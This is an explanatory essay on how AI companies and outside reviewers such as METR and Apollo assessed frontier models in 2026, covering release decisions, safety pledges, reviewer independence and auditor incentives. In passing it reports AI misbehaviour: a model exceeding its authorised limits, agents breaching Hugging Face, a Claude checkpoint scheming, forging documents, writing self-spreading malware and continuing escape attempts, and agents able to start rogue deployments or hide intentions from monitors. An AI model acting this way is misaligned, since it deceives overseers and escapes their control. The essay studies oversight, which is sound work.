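OpenAI gathered better evidence before making its decision on Astra. After the company warned in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, the model scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Besides the browser break-in described earlier, it gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account in work led by experts.

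On September 1, OpenAI declared that the threshold had been met and judged that its safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. It began the restricted release two days later. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or his delegate decides. The caution blocked some legitimate security work and delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. OpenAI also said that monitoring customers' tasks took significant computing power.

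The framework was stricter than this on one point, requiring OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had rated Astra without making that update and was improvising its safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had only recently begun the update.

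The rule doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard in the framework before resuming work, and the company did pause work and specify controls for Astra. But it wrote those controls for a model it already had and wanted to sell, which has the same weakness as setting a threshold after seeing the score. Although OpenAI's precautions were substantial, they depended on its judgement in August rather than on a standard it had committed to beforehand.

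On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI said it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI presented the decision as its own, and said that, in general, its advisory group may review such judgements and the board committee oversees them. The company gave up at least several weeks of sales of what would have been its newest model, but it hasn't published an estimate of the loss.

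Insiders noticed the behavioural faults in both GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra before release. With GPT-6.1 Astra, they had test results rather than an impression, which probably made it easier to refuse release. OpenAI also had much more to fear in September 2026, two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It's hard to tell whether the company's procedures had improved or the breach had frightened everyone involved.

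### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Internal reviewers can refuse more easily when the company has already promised to stop. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train or release models beyond a given level of danger without adequate safeguards, and to pause if necessary. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 does not include this promise. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models. It may still delay a dangerous model, but no longer intends to do so if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

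Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace, and the developers who had stopped would lose their influence and their ability to study the most advanced models. The company also said that the science of testing was too uncertain to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that it couldn't meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

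The argument works if a pause would increase the danger from other companies by more than it reduced the danger from Anthropic. This is possible, especially if those companies are close behind and have weaker safeguards. But nobody can measure either effect well, and the company making the estimate would lose billions by pausing.

Critics replied that the new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing when competitors are close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is strongest and a pledge is most needed. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine that he understood the change but worried about giving up clear thresholds, because danger could then rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

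OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause, with tighter conditions. The company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first find that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are better than a test of who has the lead because they limit how far the company can lower its safeguards, but OpenAI still judges for itself whether it has met them.

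Anthropic was right that it might have broken the old pledge under pressure, and an honest policy is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep. But the change weakened the company's own safety staff. An employee who wanted to stop a training run could once point to a rule, but now has to win an argument about how far behind the competitors are with colleagues who know more about those competitors.

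### Whether insiders can refuse

The case against internal reviewers is that the company pays and promotes them. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who keeps opposing launches may not get another one-year term. Employees can work out which opinions are welcome without being threatened. Hashim argues in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that no frontier developer, including OpenAI and Anthropic, should make the final decision on its own releases.

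The case for insiders is that they know the model and can act at once. OpenAI restricted internal work within days of its first alarming results on Astra. An outside reviewer would first have needed access, a secure place to run the model and an explanation of how it was trained. Outsiders also can't easily watch a training run that changes the model every day.

The record supports neither argument in its strongest form. Kolter's committee obtained two formal delays and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so people inside a company can refuse it. But they may not recognise a problem even when they are close to it. Weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation involved and advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain.

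A company can have its own specialists investigate the model and write the safety case, and let people whose careers don't depend on the launch decide whether to accept it. OpenAI's board committee is an attempt at this, since Kolter has a university post and no vote on the company's board. But the committee can only delay what it hears about, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents. A committee with a veto also needs its own staff and a right to see incident reports before management decides which ones matter.

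## What makes an outside review independent

An outside reviewer is any person or body outside a company's staff that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Like a board committee, an outside reviewer depends on what management shows it, but it has less standing to complain if that is too little. A reviewer can also be outside the staff without being independent, as when a consultant earns most of her income from one AI company and lets it edit her reports.

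It helps to ask what would happen to bad news. A review is independent to the extent that the reviewer can find something the company would rather keep quiet, publish it, and lose nothing by doing so. This depends on five conditions:

- *Who chooses the reviewer.* A company that chooses can pick someone lenient or replace someone strict.
- *Who pays.* A reviewer who needs the company's next contract has a reason to soften this year's report.
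- *What the reviewer may see.* Someone who sees only what the company selects has to trust the selection.
- *Who decides what to publish.* A finding that the company can suppress doesn't help anyone outside it.
- *Whether the reviewer has the skill to judge.* Experienced engineers can easily talk an amateur out of a correct suspicion.

The choice of reviewer can distort the result even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose a model has a fault that any competent reviewer would have a 70% chance of finding. The company privately consults five such reviewers, who work separately, and chooses one report to publish. The chance that all five find the fault is 0.7^5, or about 17%. The other 83% of the time, the company will have at least one clean report and could present the faulty model as sound.

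### Testing, checking and auditing

Outside review covers several jobs, and a reviewer who does one of them very well could still miss what the others would find. In the hospital example, a reviewer who *tests the model* builds a practice network and sees whether the agent can break in. A reviewer who *checks the company's tests* might discover that the agent failed the company's version only because nobody gave it a standard hacking tool. A reviewer who *audits the company's practices* might discover that employees had used the agent for a month with its monitor switched off.

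The most familiar kind of outside review is testing the model. OpenAI had outside teams use their own methods to test whether GPT-5 could, for example, plan laboratory work, carry out cyberattacks or evade oversight. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol was also a test of this kind.

METR reviewed Anthropic's own February 2026 assessment of the risks from automated research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read a version with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, saw a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer can find weak reasoning this way without running the model.

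Audits of companies' practices are newer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI in their own work. METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company had a release coming up. But the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so the exercise was stronger on access than on freedom to publish.

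The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides outside assessments by purpose. One purpose is *confirmation*, which means checking the developer's own assessment. The reviewer may repeat the developer's tests, ask whether they measure the right thing, or examine the whole argument from the results to the conclusion. These checks catch different mistakes. Repeating a biology quiz can reveal a scoring error that examining its design might miss, but it won't reveal a design flaw, such as the quiz measuring general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

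In the Forum's scheme, *robustness* means testing the developer's conclusions with different methods, which includes attacking the model's safeguards as a criminal would. *Supplementation* means lending the developer specialists or extra staff. The Forum acknowledges that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims. It would be clearer not to call it review. For example, a virologist who writes questions for a company's test does useful work but doesn't judge the test.

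The Forum's report deliberately leaves out broader audits. It also describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to be informative, which leaves the developer to decide when a review happens and how deep it goes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for much broader outside review, in which auditors examine whole companies, including their security, their internal use of models and how they make safety decisions. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit justifies. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice and is its recommended baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company's risks more broadly. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company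 had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

The levels are useful because the word "audit" on its own suggests more certainty than most reviews provide. Even a competent and honest AAL-1 audit would probably not expose a company that lied about its training data. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them are no longer true.

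To protect independence, the paper proposes disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. Some of its contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies followed its advice. That is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but these contributors also know best what companies have refused to show them.

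### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside reviewers who work inside a company with continuing access to its internal systems and staff. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, that as late as October 5 both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. By October 8, Anthropic's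 position had apparently softened.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, confidential legal advice and the models' architecture, or internal design. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

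METR can publish its views on the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to black out information only in narrow categories they agreed on in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. The six also can't share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

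On paper, this comes close to AAL-2. METR has the expertise, takes no money from Anthropic and has far more access than it did in its ten days with Claude Opus 5.5. The weak point is that Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic's own four requirements for an evaluator are expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, and they don't cover who chooses the evaluator.

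Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators permanently station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them. Another is the size of the team. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. His firm works in security testing, so he may be inclined to want more of it, but six people will clearly have to leave most of a company that size unexamined. That makes it very important that METR, rather than Anthropic, decides where they look.

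How narrow the redactions are will depend on how Anthropic reads the categories. A separate METR review in November, on how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating, shows that redactions can be extensive. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drove the speedup would help others to accelerate too.

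The second reason is a good one if faster development is dangerous. But redactions made for either reason look the same, so a reader can't tell which of them protect the public and which protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. The embedded team's right to comment on redactions helps, because METR has seen the redacted text. The public still has to trust METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only as long as METR remains independent.

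Anthropic gives other reviewers weaker rights. Reuters reported that the company is building three tiers of reviewers, with METR alone in the highest. Reviewers in the middle tier get less access but may also publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can criticise. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

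Starting a new reviewer on a small task is reasonable, because neither side knows yet whether it can trust the other with secrets. But it also makes the reviewer's prospects depend on what Anthropic thinks of the first report. Even if SecureBio is willing to criticise Anthropic, readers of its approved report can't know whether Anthropic would have approved a harsher one.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Faculty may have excellent testers, but a damning report would embarrass Accenture's business partner. Its work therefore needs stronger guarantees on publication than METR's.

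### Four projects at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four reviewers on November 16, 2026. Apollo Research, which had three days with Astra, is sending a team of six for four months. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for working covertly against their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

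METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests after post-training to see what they lack, which is what the Forum calls confirmation. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internal workings during training.

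| Reviewer | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk staff see, except customer data, legal advice and architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can redact within set categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a narrow question | Its findings, if Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
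| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This is a decent rule, but "confidential information" is much broader than the categories Anthropic describes, because almost everything inside an AI company is confidential. Apollo could end up publishing an alarming conclusion without the evidence needed to persuade readers.

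The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a manager switched off a monitor over a weekend to finish a training run. Apollo can report the gap if the logs show it. Otherwise, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

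Asking OpenAI for confirmation has some merit, because engineers can be wrong about what happened on another team, and a public accusation based on a misunderstanding would be unfair. But the request also alerts OpenAI that someone has been talking about the monitor, and in a small team the company may be able to guess who. In October, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would protect staff better if the company never learned who had said what.

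Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of reviewers but argued that the agreements don't meet Altman's September pledge to embed evaluators and give them employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI linked the projects to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House and didn't mention the pledge, and he took this as a sign that the company might be retreating from the pledge.

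He is right about the access. OpenAI gives each reviewer what it needs for an agreed project, while an evaluator with employee-level access can follow a suspicion into a part of the company that nobody thought to include in the project. If METR finds something strange in the selected training run and suspects an earlier run caused it, it may have to negotiate before it can examine the earlier run. But OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and says longer embedded projects will follow. The pledge had no public deadline, so in November 2026 it was fairer to say OpenAI hadn't kept it yet than to say it had broken it.

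Narrow projects also allow more depth. Apollo has four months to examine four claims and has promised to say which questions it couldn't assess. Six people with access to everything may learn only a little about each of the many things they look at. Ideally, a company would have both kinds of review.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers learn a lot from employees, because someone has to tell them which records exist. The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 therefore bears on the independence of reviews.

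On October 1, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported that the company accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". All three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, for which OpenAI had let in METR and Redwood Research.

The researchers gave their account a week later. Korbak wrote that he had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR and that talking to METR was his job. He said the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

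Balesni was working with other companies on preserving that ability. He said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as suggesting that he had leaked trade secrets. He denied leaking any. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang thought the message to the remaining staff was clear: "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) carried her post and Korbak's.

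OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 in a note that Financial Express reprinted in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes. They declined to give details, saying that employment matters are private.

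Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the three researchers have their reputations to defend and OpenAI hasn't published any evidence. Both accounts could be true, since the researchers could have broken a rule about documents while the company was also tired of their warnings. Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far, and six weeks later OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR.

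The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs over information, and that at least one of them says it was for talking to reviewers. If nobody has explained what the three did wrong, the safest course for an engineer who meets an Apollo researcher is to say as little as possible. OpenAI could make employees less afraid to talk, without discussing the three cases, by publishing exactly what they may tell reviewers and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules. The month before, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter asking for protection from retaliation as one of the minimum conditions for outside evaluations.

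### Whether payment distorts reports

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that many evaluators are small and could come to depend on the companies they assess. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. One case can't show how often payment distorts reports, or whether a different system would do better.

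A field experiment in India can. In the state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to try an alternative. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the others in the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

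- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Other technicians went back to some of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. The researchers' own measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors often reported readings just under the limit. The new system made them 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest people. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of about a fifth of a standard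 deviation.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to their incentives, and that better audits can change what companies do. Applying the result to AI is harder. The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Repeating the measurements may have mattered more, because an auditor who invents a reading risks being caught when a second technician takes it again with the same instrument.

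AI evaluations rarely allow such checks. The concentration of particles in a chimney can be measured against a legal limit, but two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a model would sabotage its developer. When a company redacts the evidence, nobody outside can repeat the work. Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories once it knew their true emissions, which probably explains much of the fall in pollution. An AI company may face only embarrassment if a reviewer it invited gives it a bad report.

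The market is different too. Gujarat had many auditors doing routine work, and a factory could easily replace one who was too strict. Frontier AI has few good evaluators, and a company that dismissed METR would attract bad publicity. But there are also very few frontier AI companies, so a reviewer that loses access to one loses much of what it could evaluate. The rate of misreporting in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to how often AI evaluators will misreport, but their expertise may not protect them from the same pressure.

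METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its evaluations and risk assessments. AI companies do give it access to models and free tokens, which cover model use that customers pay for. Its money comes from individual donors, charitable organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so displeasing any one company would not threaten its finances.

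METR still depends on the companies' goodwill, even though it doesn't depend on their money. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the information OpenAI redacted. They also admitted that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after a serious incident had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

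That is an unusually honest admission, and it shows that a reviewer can feel pressure from a company even when the company doesn't pay it. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, and there is no sign that they hid anything. But a reviewer with a legal right of access wouldn't have to consider whether the next company would still grant it access. Donors can also create pressure. Someone who gives money because AI seems dangerous may be less enthusiastic about a report that finds little danger, although a donor has no control over METR's access and can't redact its reports.

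Few evaluators could raise $71 million in donations. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. They also want assessors to rotate after a set period, so that none grows too comfortable with one company.

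Like the new system in Gujarat, the fund would keep the company under review from choosing its reviewer or paying it directly. But unlike Gujarat's central pool, the fund would rely on voluntary payments, which companies could stop if the assessors became too strict, unless a law or a long contract bound them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, which would be quick but would make the fund depend on an industry body at the start. They want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, and its independence would depend largely on who appointed its board. The fund also couldn't guarantee reviewers access or freedom to publish, so they would still need the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI are negotiating with their reviewers.

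### Goodfire as a hard case

OpenAI counts Goodfire among its independent assessors. Goodfire isn't part of OpenAI, has agreed to publish what it learns, and is as skilled as any reviewer on OpenAI's list. It looks inside a model during training, which is about as deep as technical access gets.

The purpose of Goodfire's work complicates its independence. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help debug them, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a later sale gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

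Suppose Goodfire notices during a training run that the model has begun to hide its intentions from the monitor, and OpenAI's researchers correct the training the same week Goodfire tells them. That warning could do more for safety than a critical report published four months later, when the model is already in use. But nobody outside would know in the meantime how close OpenAI had come to training a deceptive model, or whether its own staff would have noticed. The public also might not know if OpenAI's researchers disagreed with Goodfire and carried on.

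Goodfire's project is therefore closer to what the Forum calls supplementation than to independent review. OpenAI has good reason to want this help, but it shouldn't count the project as a review of its safety. It could turn the project into one by asking Goodfire to publish its own judgement of the training run on a fixed date, under the redaction rules that apply to Apollo, even if OpenAI's researchers disagreed.

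## What outside reviewers have found

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to look for problems its own testers might have missed. Apollo advised against deploying the version it had tested, even internally.

That version was an early checkpoint. Apollo tested it for deception and sabotage in staged scenarios, most of which included an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost". The checkpoint deceived people strategically more often than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading malicious software, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo was worried by how often the model schemed, but thought these attempts would probably have failed in the real world and that the model wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe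 by scheming.

Anthropic replied in the system card that it had seen much the same behaviour. It said this was mostly because the early checkpoint obeyed harmful standing instructions far too readily, a fault Anthropic hadn't yet trained out. It also mentioned artificial details in the tests, such as a firm named "SocialMedia Co.", but called the increase in this behaviour over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this at launch, since Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing model cards (Fortune, 2025).

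Anthropic had no Apollo test results for the corrected model. It relied instead on similar scenarios from its own automated auditor, and concluded that the final version behaved roughly like its other released models. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called the choice not to bring Apollo back strange, but thought companies that neither admit nor reduce such risks were far worse. *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a LessWrong post, argues that a second outside assessment would have been nearly as valuable as the first, because the obvious fault could have hidden subtler ones.

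The critics are right that the final model should have been retested, because the problem was only partly fixed. When the final model believed it had already begun to escape from Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic traced this to a related kind of excessive obedience, which it had trained against only very late, and relied on its security to stop a real attempt. Apollo already had its scenarios, so running them again would have been an easy way to find out how much of the original problem remained.

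### Internal models at four companies

In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* on the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used for their own work that February and March. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. It also drew on its own tests, public research and the results of a red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic. It sorted the evidence by whether the agents could do harm (means), whether they might try (motive) and whether they could succeed despite the safeguards (opportunity).

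The report concentrates on "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it withstand serious countermeasures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The finding is tentative and concerns only what could have happened, but it came from people who had tested the models and knew how the companies monitored them.

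METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the exercise as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. METR also disclosed its weaknesses. Any company could have left without the public knowing until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and didn't need for its main conclusion, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

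METR made some of these choices to stay on good terms with the companies. It lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, and it did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

It is hard to tell whether the May report changed anything. Each company also received a private report, so the companies may have corrected weaknesses that were never made public. Because METR didn't rank the four, no single company was under much pressure to announce a change.

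### Reviews of a company's own argument

In 2025, while preparing a set of open-weight models called gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to train them up to its High threshold in biology or cybersecurity to estimate the most an attacker could achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to spend several weeks examining its methods and results.

OpenAI changed the final training procedure in response to the reviewers' recommendations. It recorded which ones it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a company acting on outside advice. The reviewers improved the test, but OpenAI still decided whether to release the models.

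METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and its *Featured Research* lists three such reviews between October 2025 and May 2026. The first covered a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers drafts with and without its redactions, so they could see what would be withheld from the public.

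METR's review of May 2026 was more critical. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and found a miscount in a staff survey. According to METR's updated review, Anthropic shared the survey questions and details of how it had followed up with participants, and METR expected the company to revise the public report accordingly. The correction was useful, but it came about three months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered.

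METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026. The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after the company commented. METR's next work on Anthropic went much deeper, and the company removed a great deal from it.

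### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

If models improve faster, a company has less time to prepare safeguards before the next dangerous capability arrives. METR therefore tried to measure how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and how much of the speedup came from using AI to develop AI. METR had access from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff.

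Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithms, spending on agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject worked closely with METR. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews didn't cover the most sensitive topics.

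METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff judged that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not be surprising. The main statistical estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A ratio of 1.9, for example, would mean that the index now rises almost as much in one year as it used to in two.

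| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's models on its index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | Varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | None reported |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, in its Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | None reported |

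METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz noted that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. The evidence for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

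METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's extra help.

Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on Slack. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. That seems right, since an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for a training run.

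The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But more automation could speed up the research further. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

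### Relying on METR's judgement

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it couldn't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they concealed. Readers can't check the evidence that persuaded METR most, only that its conclusion is consistent with the published benchmark estimate. In a post carried by ETV Bharat, METR wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

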